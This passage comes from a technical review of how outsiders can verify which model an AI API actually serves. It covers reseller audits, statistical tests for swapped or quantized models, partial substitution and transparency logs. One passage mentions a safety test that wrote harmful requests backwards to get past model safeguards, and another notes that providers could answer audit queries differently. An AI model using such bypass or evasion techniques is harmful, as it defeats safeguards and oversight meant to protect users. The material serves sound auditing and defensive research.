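Abraham and Bucknall conclude that an evaluator who records the hash can later verify that the served version is bit-for-bit identical to the one tested. This conclusion is slightly too strong, since the customer still has to trust Replicate to run the files that the hash identifies. All nine companies scored zero for verification because of the same reliance on the provider's word. Replicate's system protects users well against routine updates and honest mistakes, which are probably the most common causes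 of problems, but does little against a host that is willing to lie.

The Scorecard's separate rating for hosts hardly reflects these differences. It has four questions, and six of the seven hosts scored three points, while Fireworks AI scored two. Together AI and Replicate therefore have the same score as hosts that neither publish precision nor offer content hashes.

### Terms of service that discourage testing

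Where a provider discloses little, outsiders can test the service themselves, but its terms may restrict this. Abraham and Bucknall found restrictions that could affect benchmarking at six of the nine companies. Only Cohere's terms mention benchmarking explicitly, forbidding use of the service "for any other benchmarking or competitive purposes". OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI have broader clauses against using their services to compete with them, which a company could plausibly apply to benchmarking. The Scorecard counts both kinds of clause as restrictions.

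Companies do enforce such clauses. In July 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to the Claude API under a competing-product clause, and according to press reports, benchmarking was among Anthropic's concerns. OpenAI is a direct rival, so the case is weak evidence of how Anthropic would treat a university. Academic researchers have published long series of measurements of OpenAI's API and direct comparisons of Google's, so the clauses have not stopped all such work. They are more likely to deter commercial auditors and firms that also build AI products, because their lawyers will read the terms and a rival might invoke them.

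Together AI is the host most open about precision, but its terms prohibit "competitive analysis or benchmarking", and benchmarking is one of the obvious ways to check whether its precision labels are correct. Abraham and Bucknall propose rules on when providers must disclose changes. They also recommend legal protection for benchmarking done in good faith for research, auditing or public oversight.

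### Changing labels behind fixed names

OpenAI's older API can return a short label, system_fingerprint, with each answer to identify the backend configuration that handled the request. This gives developers a more direct signal of change than a change log. Ristea and Mavroudis tested whether the label stays the same when the model name does. From 11 March to 10 May 2026, they repeatedly sent batches of 100 identical requests to each of six model names, collecting 11,600 labels per name and 69,600 in total.

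| Model name requested | Kind of name | Share of the most common label | Distinct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-2024-05-13 | Snapshot | 18.8% | 37 |
| gpt-4o-2024-11-20 | Snapshot | 14.8% | 77 |
| gpt-4o-2024-08-06 | Snapshot | 10.2% | 129 |
| gpt-4o | Alias | 10.4% | 137 |
| gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 | Snapshot | 8.4% | 163 |
| gpt-4.1 | Alias | 7.2% | 223 |

The dated snapshots varied less than the aliases that pointed to them, but none came close to a single configuration. Even for the steadiest name, the most common label accounted for under a fifth of the answers, so two answers picked at random from the two months would carry different labels at least 81% of the time. A developer who treated each new label as a warning would get warnings almost constantly.

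The variation came from OpenAI's side. Ristea and Mavroudis kept the prompt, account, internet address and all settings the same, including the temperature and seed, which control randomness in the choice of tokens. They varied only the time of the request. The backend was therefore changing over time, or differed between groups of machines, or both.

None of this shows that the weights changed, since the label may also reflect the serving software, the type of chip and other settings. If a company runs one model on many groups of machines with slightly different software, users will see many labels in a single afternoon without any update, so the 223 labels for gpt-4.1 should not be counted as 223 updates.

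The labels seem to depend on the model snapshot as well as the machines. The alias gpt-4o shared 121 of its 137 labels with the August 2024 snapshot, which OpenAI's documentation listed as the alias's target. The alias gpt-4.1 likewise shared 156 labels with its April 2025 snapshot. No other pair of names shared a label, though different models probably would share some if the labels described only the machines. The overlap is modest evidence that OpenAI was sending requests for the aliases to the documented snapshots. Sixteen labels appeared under gpt-4o but not under the August snapshot. They may be rare configurations that the other sample missed, or the alias may sometimes have pointed elsewhere.

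Ristea and Mavroudis conclude that the label cannot serve as a stable reference for an evaluation, and the data support that conclusion. Determining whether the snapshots themselves are unstable in a way that matters requires comparing the answers. The hourly tests by Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues come closer to this because they track the probabilities a model assigns to its output. OpenAI has marked the label as deprecated and left it out of its newer Responses API, so developers who move to that API lose this imperfect signal.

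### Resellers of official models

A customer who buys access through an undocumented reseller has less information than one who buys directly from OpenAI or Google. An audit of these "shadow APIs" by Zhang and colleagues, which appeared in March 2026, began with papers accepted at two AI conferences in 2024. Among 92 projects whose public code called a language model's API, 21 used at least one reseller. The team then searched GitHub for other projects that used the same web addresses, which led to the 17 services and 187 papers mentioned earlier. These findings show that using resellers had become common, though an address in a project's code does not prove that the published results came through it.

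Individuals who did not disclose verifiable identities ran 15 of the 17 services, and four services had shut down by the time the team wrote up its results. Demand comes partly from researchers in places such as China, where OpenAI does not offer its API, and partly from people looking for lower prices.

The audit tested eight models at each of three popular resellers, for a total of 24 endpoints. Between September and December 2025, the team sent the same questions to the resellers and to the official APIs, running each test three times. On mathematics and science questions, the three resellers scored on average 2.6, 6.5 and 9.8 percentage points below the official services. Some gaps were much larger. On AIME 2025, a set of competition mathematics problems, Google's Gemini-2.5-pro scored 40 points lower at one reseller, and DeepSeek's reasoning model scored almost 39 points lower at the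 same one.

Safety results also differed at the resellers. In one test, the team wrote harmful requests backwards to get them past a model's safeguards, then rated how harmful the answers were from 0 to 1. Gemini-2.5-flash scored 0.90 through Google's API but about 0.67 through the resellers, so a researcher who used a reseller would have reported that the model was safer than it was. The lower score may partly reflect worse answers rather than better safeguards, since the same endpoints also did badly on medical and legal questions. Some other differences are too small to mean much. For example, GPT-5-mini's score in another test doubled at one reseller, but only from 0.02 to 0.04.

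Of the 24 endpoints tested, 11 (45.8%) failed the fingerprint check, each matching a model other than the advertised one. Three more matched the right model, but much less closely than the official service did. When the team tested the fingerprinting program on endpoints they had set up themselves, it wrongly flagged 3% of honest cases. At that rate, 24 honest endpoints would produce fewer than one failure on average, so chance alone is unlikely to explain 11. However, the false-positive rate may be higher for real resellers, because their software can alter settings or prompts even when it sends requests to the right model.

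The eleven failures are also mixed. Only four matched a model from a different developer, such as the endpoint sold as OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini that answered like Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba. Two endpoints sold as DeepSeek's reasoning model matched the company's ordinary chat model, which would be a downgrade. One sold as DeepSeek's chat model matched a March 2025 release and could have been an older version of the right model. The remaining four matched a larger or newer model from the same family, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5-mini. A reseller trying to save money would have little reason to do that, so these four may be errors by the program or careless routing.

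Even some of the matches with another developer's model are doubtful. At two resellers, the model sold as GPT-5 matched GLM-4-9B, a small open model, yet it scored only 2 to 8 points below the official GPT-5 on AIME 2025. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a substitute can score about as well as the claimed model on standard tests. They have good evidence for this with GPT-4o-mini, which scored 44.61% on a set of graduate-level science questions, against 42.93% for Qwen2.5-7B. But Qwen2.5-7B scored only 3.33% on AIME, and it is hard to believe that another model of about that size could come within 8 points of GPT-5. The program may have misidentified the model, or the resellers may have sent some requests to GPT-5 and others to a cheaper model.

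The largest drops came from endpoints that passed the identity check. Gemini-2.5-flash matched the correct fingerprint at all three resellers, yet its medical score fell by more than half and its legal score fell by 40 to 43 points. The three resellers' results were nearly identical, which suggests a shared cause. Eleven of the 17 services run on the same family of open-source relay software, and several may buy from the same supplier. Zhang and colleagues guess that the resellers served the real model with its reasoning switched off or cut short to save money. Truncated input or altered prompts could have had a similar effect. Buyers apparently got the right weights, but in a deployed configuration that did not work properly.

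Across the 24 endpoints, the price relative to the official rate did not predict how much accuracy a buyer would lose, though the sample is too small to rule out a modest benefit from paying more. One reseller charged 9% more than OpenAI for the GPT-4o-mini endpoint whose answers resembled those of Qwen2.5-7B.

These figures describe three resellers over four months, and Zhang and colleagues do not extend them to the other 14 services. They are even weaker evidence about OpenAI, Google or the large cloud platforms, which document where a request goes and have far more to lose if they are caught silently replacing a model.

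### Where outside observation stops

A change in a service's answers is much easier to notice than to explain. If a model starts refusing more medical questions, the company may have retrained it, edited its system prompt, tightened a filter or begun sending some requests to another model. Abraham and Bucknall did not try to measure any of these layers, because customers cannot inspect a closed model's weights or full system prompt, and no API in their sample reports how it routes requests between servers. Measurements from one account may also miss a version the company is testing on other users or in another country. Chatbots are even harder to study, because none of the seven companies with a chatbot discloses which dated snapshot it uses. A test of the API may therefore not apply to the product that most people use.

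Outsiders also cannot test a configuration that the provider has already replaced. Someone who suspects in June that a model changed in April needs answers from before April for comparison, and often nobody has kept them. Zhang and colleagues therefore advise researchers who use resellers to repeat a few identity tests every day or every few thousand requests, and to publish their raw answers along with the address, model name and response time of each request. Keeping the same records for official services would let later readers compare the old model's answers with the new one's.

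## Controlled tests of detecting a swapped model from its answers

When a test flags a commercial service, outsiders usually can't find out whether the test was right, so researchers build the altered service themselves. They take a model whose weights they have, quantize it, retrain it or replace it with another model, and count how often a test detects the change. A live service may behave differently, but these experiments are the best way to learn how often a test is wrong.

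### Comparing two distributions

Most services pick each token partly at random, so an unchanged model can answer the same question differently twice. The auditor therefore has to compare collections of answers rather than a single pair. Let *P* be the distribution of answers from a trusted reference and *Q* the distribution from the service, for the same prompts and settings. The null hypothesis is that *P* = *Q*. The auditor samples both, measures how far apart the samples are, and raises an alarm if the difference is larger than chance would usually produce.

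A test's *false alarm rate* is the probability that it flags an unchanged service, and its *power* is the probability that it flags a changed one. The auditor usually fixes the false alarm rate in advance, often at 5%, and then looks for the test with the most power. A rate of 5% is tolerable for a single audit, but a monitor that ran such a test every hour would raise about 438 false alarms a year. Power depends on the size of the change and the number of queries, so a claim that a test "detects quantization" means little without stating both.

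### Tests on whole answers

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, put the problem in this form, and most later methods measure themselves against theirs. Their auditor uses 25 prompts, each asking the model to continue a snippet of Wikipedia, and collects about ten answers per prompt from each side, up to 50 tokens long. The similarity of two answers to the same prompt is the number of positions at which they have the same token. The test statistic, the maximum mean discrepancy, combines three averages:

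average similarity within the reference + average similarity within the service − 2 × average similarity between the two

Suppose two answers from the reference match at 12 positions on average, and so do two answers from the service, but an answer from one side matches an answer from the other at only 9. The statistic, before scaling, is 12 + 12 − 2 × 9 = 6. If both sides ran the same model, the three averages would be about equal and the statistic would be near zero. To learn how large a value chance can produce, the auditor draws both samples from the reference and repeats the calculation 1,000 times. An auditor who can't draw more reference answers can instead shuffle the existing answers from both sides between the two groups.

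With 250 answers from each side, the test had a median power of 77.4% against a mixture of quantized and watermarked models (a watermark is a hidden statistical pattern in the text). It did much worse at telling 32-bit weights from 16-bit ones. Replacing the whole model was easier to detect. Even when the test compared characters instead of tokens, which is harder, it detected every swap except some within Meta's Llama family, where power fell to about 75%. It also had more than 50% power against a model retrained with a single pass through 1,000 examples. This held even when the examples were computer code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia, so retraining on code had changed the model's answers to unrelated prompts. *AgentProv* (2026) applies the same statistic to AI agents, comparing which tools they choose instead of the words they write.

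In summer 2024 Gao and colleagues tried the test on 31 endpoints at nine companies that hosted Llama models, and it flagged 11. Each audit cost less than a dollar. They treated both 32-bit and 16-bit weights as legitimate, since both were common. Results depended on the prompts, and some endpoints passed on Wikipedia text but failed on programming questions. Every Perplexity endpoint failed. One gave answers that differed from those of Meta's weights about as much as GPT-3.5-Turbo's do, but they looked like the answers of a Llama model with less variety than usual, which an undisclosed setting could explain. A large difference in answers is therefore weak evidence of a different model. The paper discloses that Liang, a co-author, co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed.

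Counting matches position by position makes the older test sensitive to small shifts in the text. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, found that it flagged a Mistral model hosted by Hugging Face in every trial. The host was dropping a space at the start of each answer, which shifted every later character by one position. When they restored the space, the test flagged the endpoint in only 21% of trials.

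Their own test asks how typical each answer is of the reference model:

1. The auditor sends a prompt to the service once and to a local copy of the model 100 times.
2. For every token in every answer, the local copy gives its rank among all the tokens that could have come next, where 1 is the most probable. The score of an answer is the average logarithm of these ranks.
3. The auditor works out where the service's answer falls among the 100 local scores, as a percentile, breaking ties at random.
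4. After 100 prompts there are 100 percentiles. If the service runs the same model, they should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. A standard test, the Cramér–von Mises test, measures how uneven they are.

The service answers each prompt only once, and the prompts come from a collection of real conversations, so the audit looks like ordinary traffic. Each audit takes a lot of local computing because it requires 10,000 reference answers.

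Zhu and colleagues varied the share of requests sent to the altered model from none to all and averaged the test's power over that range. For 4-bit copies of three models, the averages were 0.39, 0.59 and 0.64, all above the older test's, by margins ranging from small to large. The method easily detected all three hidden prompts designed to break a model's safety training, with averages of at least 0.86. For 8-bit copies of Gemma and Mistral models, the average was 0.049. Raising an alarm at random 5% of the time would score 0.05, so with 100 queries the method did no better than chance on these copies.

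### The case against relying on answers

Results like these support the argument in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) that checks on a service's output are unreliable against a dishonest provider. The paper tested several published methods on difficult cases. A classifier that could tell different models apart by their writing did little better than guessing when the substitute was a quantized copy of the right model. A statistical test on the text lost its power when the provider swapped the model for only 20% of requests.

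Log probabilities reveal more about a model than its text does, but they can vary even when the model stays the same. Servers process many users' requests together in batches, and the batch size can slightly change the arithmetic. Different chips and software add more variation. An auditor who requires log probabilities to match exactly will therefore flag models that haven't changed, while one who rounds them generously may miss a small real change. Many services also don't return log probabilities. Cai and colleagues see hardware attestation as a better way to verify which model is running.

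Their objections concern numerical noise, subtle changes and partial substitution. Later work has dealt with the noise best.

### Detecting a change from one token

Instead of trying to remove the noise, Chauvin and colleagues measure it. Their log probability tracking, published in December 2025, sends a service the single letter "x" and asks for one token in reply, together with the log probabilities of the most likely candidates (up to 20 of them). It repeats this several times in each of two periods and averages each candidate's log probability within each period. The statistic is the average absolute difference between the two sets of averages:

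*S* = (1/*n*) Σ |*a*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ|

where *aᵢ* and *bᵢ* are the averages for candidate *i* in the two periods, and *n* is the number of candidates. If a candidate is missing from a reply, the method gives it the lowest value in that reply. To judge whether *S* is large, the auditor shuffles the replies between the periods many times and counts how often the shuffled data give an equal or larger value. Noise that is present in both periods survives the shuffling, so it doesn't cause an alarm by itself.

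Log probability tracking was tested on 290 altered copies of five small open models. Some copies had more training, some had lost a fraction of their weights, and others had random noise added to every weight. Success was measured by AUC, the probability that a test gives a changed model a higher score than an unchanged one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect test gives 1. Log probability tracking reached 0.915, compared with 0.670 for the test by Gao and colleagues and 0.878 for a set of 100 algebra questions. At GPT-4.1's prices, a year of hourly tests would cost 14 cents, against $146 and $332 for the other two. The method could detect a single step of fine-tuning on one conversation.

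The test was less sensitive to LoRA, a cheap and popular kind of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights. One LoRA step moved the smallest model's weights about 3,000 times less than an ordinary step. These experiments are good evidence that log probabilities remain useful despite noise, as long as the auditor compares the service's log probabilities with its own earlier ones. Comparing a service with a local copy on other hardware is harder, because the difference in hardware would also affect the log probabilities.

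The hourly tests of 189 live endpoints detected 37 suspected changes at 29 of them. Chauvin and colleagues had no way to confirm a change independently, so they counted one only if the statistic exceeded its recent average by 12 standard deviations and was also large in absolute terms. Thirty-four of the changes affected models with open weights, which users might have expected to be the most stable. When asked about earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks did not reply, and the hosts Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly.

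None of the 37 occurred at OpenAI, where the researchers monitored 19 endpoints for almost seven years combined. Ristea and Mavroudis later found OpenAI's configuration labels changing almost constantly. The two studies cover different periods, but together they suggest that most new labels come with no large shift in the model's output. The method could still have missed small, frequent shifts, because they would have raised the variation used to judge each new result.

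Only 23% of the endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues could reach through OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI services, returned log probabilities. A provider can also make the test more expensive. In September 2025, GPT-4.1 endpoints on OpenRouter began rejecting requests for fewer than 16 tokens, though OpenAI's own API still accepted them.

Most services therefore need to be tested with a method that uses only their text output. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne et al., 2026) describes one. At temperature zero, a service should always return the most probable token, but for a few prompts, which the paper calls *border inputs*, the top two tokens are so close in probability that the service sometimes returns one and sometimes the other. A very small change to the model can break the tie, so that the service returns the same token every time.

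They also showed mathematically that whether the best possible test can detect a small change depends on a signal-to-noise ratio, which compares how far the change moves the output probabilities with the randomness of sampling. As the temperature falls towards zero, this ratio falls to zero if one token is the most likely, but grows without limit if two or more tie for most likely (except for changes in a few special directions). At low temperature, most prompts are therefore almost useless for detecting a small change, while border inputs are extremely sensitive to it.

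To find border inputs, the auditor sends short random prompts three times each and keeps those that produce more than one answer. The auditor then records 50 answers to each of five such prompts as a baseline, and later collects three answers to each for a test. If the two leading tokens are tied on every prompt, an unchanged service gives the same token three times in a row with probability 2 × (1/2)³ = 1/4. The probability that this happens on all five prompts is (1/4)⁵, or about one in a thousand, so fifteen one-token answers can be strong evidence of a change.

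On altered copies of nine open models, this method reached an AUC of 0.9, with hourly tests costing $2.20 a year. At the same cost, a temperature-zero version of Gao and colleagues' test reached 0.61. Even after a single step of fine-tuning, the new method's AUC was 0.87. It found border inputs at 78% of 131 live endpoints, although some reasoning models needed more expensive queries. It failed on two models hosted on Amazon's Bedrock because the service hid the reasoning before the visible answer.

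In an earlier trial outside the laboratory, the researchers monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and found lasting changes at eight. At least one change was confirmed by an entry in Together AI's public change log, which showed that the company had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion parameters.

These two methods weaken the claim by Cai and colleagues that subtle changes escape software checks. They don't settle it for quantization, because the tests used only copies altered by fine-tuning, deleting weights or adding noise. Quantization changes weights throughout a model, so a method that detects the effect of one training step would probably detect quantization too. A controlled test on 8-bit copies would be easy to run and more convincing than this inference.

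### When only some requests go to a substitute

A provider can save money by sending a cheaper model only a fraction of the requests. Suppose it sends 5% of them, chosen at random. The chance that a single query goes to the right model is 0.95, and the chance that 59 queries all do is 0.95⁵⁹, or about 0.05. So 59 queries give the auditor about a 95% chance that at least one reached the substitute:

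1 − 0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.95

That doesn't mean that the auditor will recognise the substituted answer. Two models often give equally plausible replies to the same question. Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, describe the problem with two further quantities. Let ε be the substituted share, *q* the chance that an answer from the substitute looks unusual for the advertised model, and α the chance that an honest answer looks just as unusual. The share of unusual answers is then

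(1 − ε)α + ε*q*

If a substitute model answers 5% of queries, and one in five of its answers looks unusual while the original model's answers never do, each query has a 0.05 × 0.2 = 1% chance of exposing the substitute. An auditor then needs 299 queries for a 95% chance of seeing at least one unusual answer, compared with 59 if every substituted answer looked unusual.

But honest models also produce unusual answers. If 1% of honest answers look unusual, an honest service will produce about three in 299 queries, so finding one doesn't show that the model was swapped. The auditor has to distinguish a rate of 1% from 1.95%, which takes roughly 1,800 queries for 95% power and a 5% false alarm rate.

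The number of queries needed also grows faster as the substituted share shrinks. When honest answers never look unusual, halving the share doubles the number of queries. When they sometimes do, the number approaches four times as many, as it does for a test that measures the overall distance between two distributions. At a 5% share, the distribution of percentiles in the rank-based test moves only a twentieth as far as it would under complete substitution. Zhu and colleagues show that the required number of queries grows with the inverse square of that distance, so the test needs about 400 times as many queries as it would under complete substitution.

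All of these figures assume that every query has the same independent chance of going to the substitute, but real routing may not work that way. Anthropic's 2025 routing error affected some users repeatedly and others not at all. If a provider assigned whole accounts to the substitute, an auditor with one account could send 1,800 queries and reach only the right model. Routing by topic causes a similar problem, since a test made of Wikipedia snippets, or the letter "x", will never trigger a filter for questions about biology.

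Zhang, Zhang and Qin built IRIS, a test that estimates the necessary budget before the audit begins. It asks models for random numbers or strings. Models' answers aren't truly random, and each model has its own biases, so a program can learn which answers are unusual for the advertised model. For pairs of models that pilot runs had shown to be distinguishable, the test detected a substitution 85% of the time on average when 30% of requests went to the substitute, with a false alarm rate of 1.7%. It could also estimate the substituted share to within four percentage points if it had already learned the substitute's biases.

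When the same team compared providers that offered the same model, IRIS flagged 14 of 15 pairs, which the researchers attribute to differences in quantization and serving software. This sensitivity is useful to an auditor looking for any difference, but it is a problem for one who wants to accuse a provider of serving the wrong model.

### Allowing for honest differences

Honest hosts choose different temperatures and system prompts. Some also apply penalties that discourage a model from repeating itself, usually without documenting them. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses the null hypothesis that a service matches any one of a range of legitimate setups, rather than a single reference setup.

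Their method relies on a difference in how the two kinds of change affect a batch of answers. An unusual temperature makes all the answers somewhat more or less predictable. A substitute that handles a tenth of the requests leaves most answers alone but adds a few that the advertised model would be very unlikely to write. The audit works as follows:

1. The auditor sends 200 different prompts to the service and saves one answer to each.
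2. A local copy of the advertised model reads each answer and calculates how surprising its tokens are. The score *z* is the surprise beyond what the model would expect from its own writing, divided by the standard deviation of that surprise.
3. The auditor recalculates the scores at temperatures from 0.30 to 1.80 and keeps the temperature that brings their total closest to zero. This removes most of the shift that affects the whole batch.
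4. The auditor counts the answers whose score is still above 3.
5. The auditor compares the count with a threshold. To set it, the local model answers other prompts under 16 to 19 legitimate setups. For each setup, the auditor finds the count that honest batches exceed no more than 5% of the time, and the highest of these counts becomes the threshold.

The researchers tried this on two open models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B-it, at 26 endpoints that they classed as honest based on the hosts' documentation and a short check. The highest false alarm rate was 6.9%. To measure how often the audit detects a swap, they mixed answers from real substitute services with answers from the correct model. The audit cost less than 16 cents in API charges and took two to eight minutes on one graphics processor.

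| Advertised model | Substitute | Answers | Power at 5% substituted | At 10% | At 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, outside host | Short | 9% | 33% | 73% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, outside host | Long | 19% | 69% | 98% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, developer's platform | Long | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Short | 76% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | Gemma-4-26B-A4B | Short | 29% | 89% | 100% |
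| Gemma-4-31B-it | Gemma-4-26B-A4B | Long | 95% | 100% | 100% |

The top row shows that an auditor can sample substituted answers without recognising them. With 200 queries and a 5% share, about ten answers come from the substitute, and the auditor is almost certain to have at least one. But the threshold for that setting is seven, so the test needs eight unusual answers to raise an alarm. When the substitute is the previous release of the same model, it seldom produces that many, and the audit catches it only 9% of the time.

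A model from another family is much easier to detect than an older release. Across all 16 combinations of substitute and setting, the test's median power was 99% when 10% of requests were substituted. The exception was the previous Qwen release served on its developer's own platform. The test almost never detected it in long answers, even with 400 queries and a quarter of requests substituted. The same release was easy to detect at that share when an outside host served it. The way a substitute is served can therefore hide it as effectively as its resemblance to the advertised model.

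Mei and colleagues also adapted the two older text tests to the same range of legitimate setups. With 200 queries on short answers, both tests had zero power to detect a 10% substitution. They respond to any overall shift, so a threshold high enough to avoid flagging any honest host is too high to detect a small fraction of substituted answers. This result depends on how Mei and colleagues adapted the tests, although a version closer to the original sampling of Gao and colleagues also failed on both substitutes tested.

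The verdict depends heavily on the list of setups treated as legitimate. When the researchers left repetition penalties off the list, the test flagged the Qwen developer's own endpoint in 27% of audits. An endpoint that openly adds its own system prompt failed in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones, although nobody had shown that its weights were wrong. The list also includes some 8-bit and 4-bit versions of the weights, and hosts that used a 4-bit format usually passed on short answers. A customer who regards an undisclosed 4-bit copy as a cheaper substitute would need a different test.

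Cai and colleagues were therefore right that partial substitution defeats the older tests, but they underestimated what text alone can reveal. A few hundred ordinary queries can now expose a provider that sends a tenth of its traffic to another model, for most choices of that model. They are still right that substitution is hard to detect from text when the substitute is closely related to the advertised model or handles a very small share of traffic. A provider that recognises audit queries and answers them differently can still defeat any of these tests. Natural prompts are harder to recognise, but Zhu and colleagues did not test their method against a provider that knew how it worked.

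### Open and closed models

What an auditor can conclude also depends on the available reference.

| Method | Reference | What the service must return | Answers needed from the service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model Equality Testing | Weights, another service or the same service's past | Text | About 250 |
| Rank-based test | Weights | Text | 100 |
| API-TAIL | Weights | Text | 200 |
| IRIS | A trusted service or local copy | Text | Set by a pilot |
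| Log probability tracking | The same service's past, or another service | Log probabilities | 10 single tokens in the laboratory tests |
| Border inputs | The same service's past | Text at minimum temperature | 15 single tokens |

The rank-based test and API-TAIL need a trusted copy of the weights, because they use the advertised model to score each answer. Anyone with enough computing power can meet that requirement for an open model. The developer of a closed model would have to give the auditor access to a copy, and the auditor would still need a way to confirm that it was the right one.

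Without such access, an outsider can check a reseller of a closed model against the developer's official API, as the audit of shadow APIs did. But the official API can only be compared with its own past answers. That comparison can show that the service changed between March and June, but not whether in March it was running the model described in the safety report. If the company had served a quantized copy from the first day, every later comparison would match the baseline.

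In their live monitoring, Chauvin and colleagues compared each day's log probabilities with those of the day before, which works well for sudden changes. But if a company moved its traffic to a new version over several weeks, the difference between two consecutive days might never be large enough to detect. Comparing each day with the original baseline as well would catch a gradual change, though the effects of months of harmless adjustments to chips and software would also accumulate in that comparison.

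## How a transparency log works and what it would record for an AI service

Comparing a closed model's answers over time can't show what the company was running at the start. A record from the first day would help, provided the company couldn't secretly change it later. With an ordinary change log, the company can edit or delete old entries, and readers who kept no copy won't know. A *transparency log* is a public list whose operator can add entries but can't alter old ones undetected. The operator could still rewrite the files on its own disks, but anyone who had saved a short hash of the log beforehand could detect the change.

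### Eight records in a tree

Suppose an AI company adds a record each time it changes a service, and has made eight so far. It hashes each record, which gives eight hashes, L1 to L8. Then it joins neighbouring hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this until only one hash remains, the *root*:

```
                root
             /        \
           E            F
         /   \        /   \
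        A     B      C     D
       / \   / \    / \   / \
      L1 L2 L3 L4  L5 L6 L7 L8
```

A is the hash of L1 and L2 together, E is the hash of A and B, and the root is the hash of E and F. This is a *Merkle tree*. Changing one word of record 6 changes L6, and therefore C, F and the root. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, specifies the same tree for logs of website certificates. It also has the log put a 0 byte in front of each record and a 1 byte in front of each pair of hashes before hashing them, so that nobody can pass off a pair of hashes as a record.

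A customer who has record 6 and the root may want to check that the log contains the record without downloading the other seven. The company sends an *inclusion proof*, which here consists of three hashes: L5, D and E. The customer then does the following:

1. Hash record 6 to get L6.
2. Hash L5 with L6 to get C.
3. Hash C with D to get F.
4. Hash E with F, and compare the result with the root.

If the two match, record 6 is in the tree. Doubling the log adds one hash to the proof, so a proof for a log with a million entries needs about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes with SHA-256.

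A *consistency proof* shows that a later tree extends an earlier one. Say the customer saved the root when the log had six records. That root was the hash of E and C, which together cover records 1 to 6. The log now has eight records, and the company sends C, D and E. The customer hashes E with C and should get the old root, then hashes C with D to get F, and E with F, and should get the new root. Both roots depend on the same E and C, so if both match, the company has added two records without changing the first six. If it had rewritten record 2, A and E would have changed, and it could not find hashes that produce both roots.

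### Checkpoints, monitors and witnesses

These proofs are of little use unless the customer has the right root. The log operator therefore signs a *checkpoint*, a short statement of the log's current size and root hash. The specification *tlog cosignature* gives an example with three lines, for the log's name, its number of entries (20,852,163) and the root, followed by signatures. An operator can't deny signing a checkpoint that carries its signature. If it signs two checkpoints with the same size but different roots, anyone who holds both can prove that it kept two histories.

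A *monitor* reads every entry and looks for ones that should not be there. Customers, researchers and the company's own security staff could all monitor an AI company's log. The security staff would recognise a change that nobody had approved. Transparency.dev's *Transparency Logs* compares an unread log to shop security cameras that nobody watches, whose footage may help to reconstruct a theft only after the thief has left.

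An operator could evade monitors by giving a customer a tree that contains a doctored record and giving the monitors one that doesn't. Both trees would pass every check above because each is internally consistent. Laurie and colleagues accept that this *split view* defeats their auditing, and conclude that users have to treat each log as a trusted third party.

Newer logs reduce that trust by adding *witnesses*. A witness stores the latest checkpoint it has seen from a log. When the log grows, the operator sends the witness a new checkpoint with a consistency proof, and the witness countersigns only if the proof is valid. Witnesses don't check what the entries contain, as Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* explains, so one witness can serve many unrelated logs with few resources. IPng's *Certificate Transparency* reports that the network operator load-tested one of its witnesses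 with 50,000 logs.

The countersignature states only the time and the root of the largest consistent tree that the witness had seen from that log. Operators may add further lines to a checkpoint, but witnesses vouch only for the first three lines. If an AI company put its current model's hash in an extra line, witnesses would not vouch for that hash.

If there are *n* witnesses, and customers' software requires *c* signatures while monitors require *m*, a split view needs at least *c* + *m* − *n* dishonest witnesses who sign both histories. In *Building a Transparent Keyserver*, the programmer Filippo Valsorda gives the example of customers who accept any 3 signatures out of 10. Monitors then need at least 8 signatures, because 3 + 8 − 10 = 1. With fewer than 8, the two groups of witnesses might not overlap.

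The keyserver that Valsorda built, a directory of encryption keys, accepts signatures from any two of three witnesses. If monitors do the same, the formula gives 1, so one dishonest witness is enough for the operator to show users and monitors different histories. Valsorda's organisation, Geomys, runs the keyserver and owns one of the witnesses, so in principle it could do this without outside help. That matters little in a demonstration, but an AI company should not be able to count its own witness towards the total.

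Few independent witnesses exist so far. Custodians hold fifteen dedicated witness devices, but all of them come from a single Google team, TrustFabric. Transparency.dev lists the team's other public witnesses as testing or staging systems, with a production version in preparation. IPng is still building its production witness.

An operator can also hide a new entry by giving monitors an old checkpoint. The first version of the keyserver had this weakness. Valsorda fixed it with about 15 lines of code that check the time on the witnesses' signatures.

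### What the proofs guarantee

The guarantees depend on two assumptions. The first is that nobody can find two different inputs with the same hash. If that holds, a valid inclusion proof means that the tree with a given root contains the record, and a valid consistency proof means that the later tree begins with the same entries as the earlier one, in the same order. The second is that observers compare checkpoints, either directly or through enough honest witnesses. If they do, everyone sees the same list.

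The mathematics behind a transparency log doesn't guarantee that an entry is true. If a company logs one model's hash and serves another, the false statement stays in the log with the company's signature. Anyone who later discovers the mismatch can use the entry as evidence, but they have to discover it some other way.

The log may also be incomplete, because a change that nobody records leaves no trace in it. Certificate Transparency, the system of logs for website certificates, was meant to address this by having browsers reject any certificate that no log contains, so that the companies issuing certificates would have to log them all. An AI customer's software could likewise refuse to use a service that can't produce an inclusion proof for its configuration, but this works only if there is a reliable way to link the log entry to the machine that answers the customer's requests.

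A company could also mislead a customer by showing a true but outdated record, because the inclusion proof for record 6 stays valid after record 7 replaces it. Valsorda notes this limit and describes work on an index that could prove which entry is the latest. Until such an index is ready, someone has to read the whole log to be sure.

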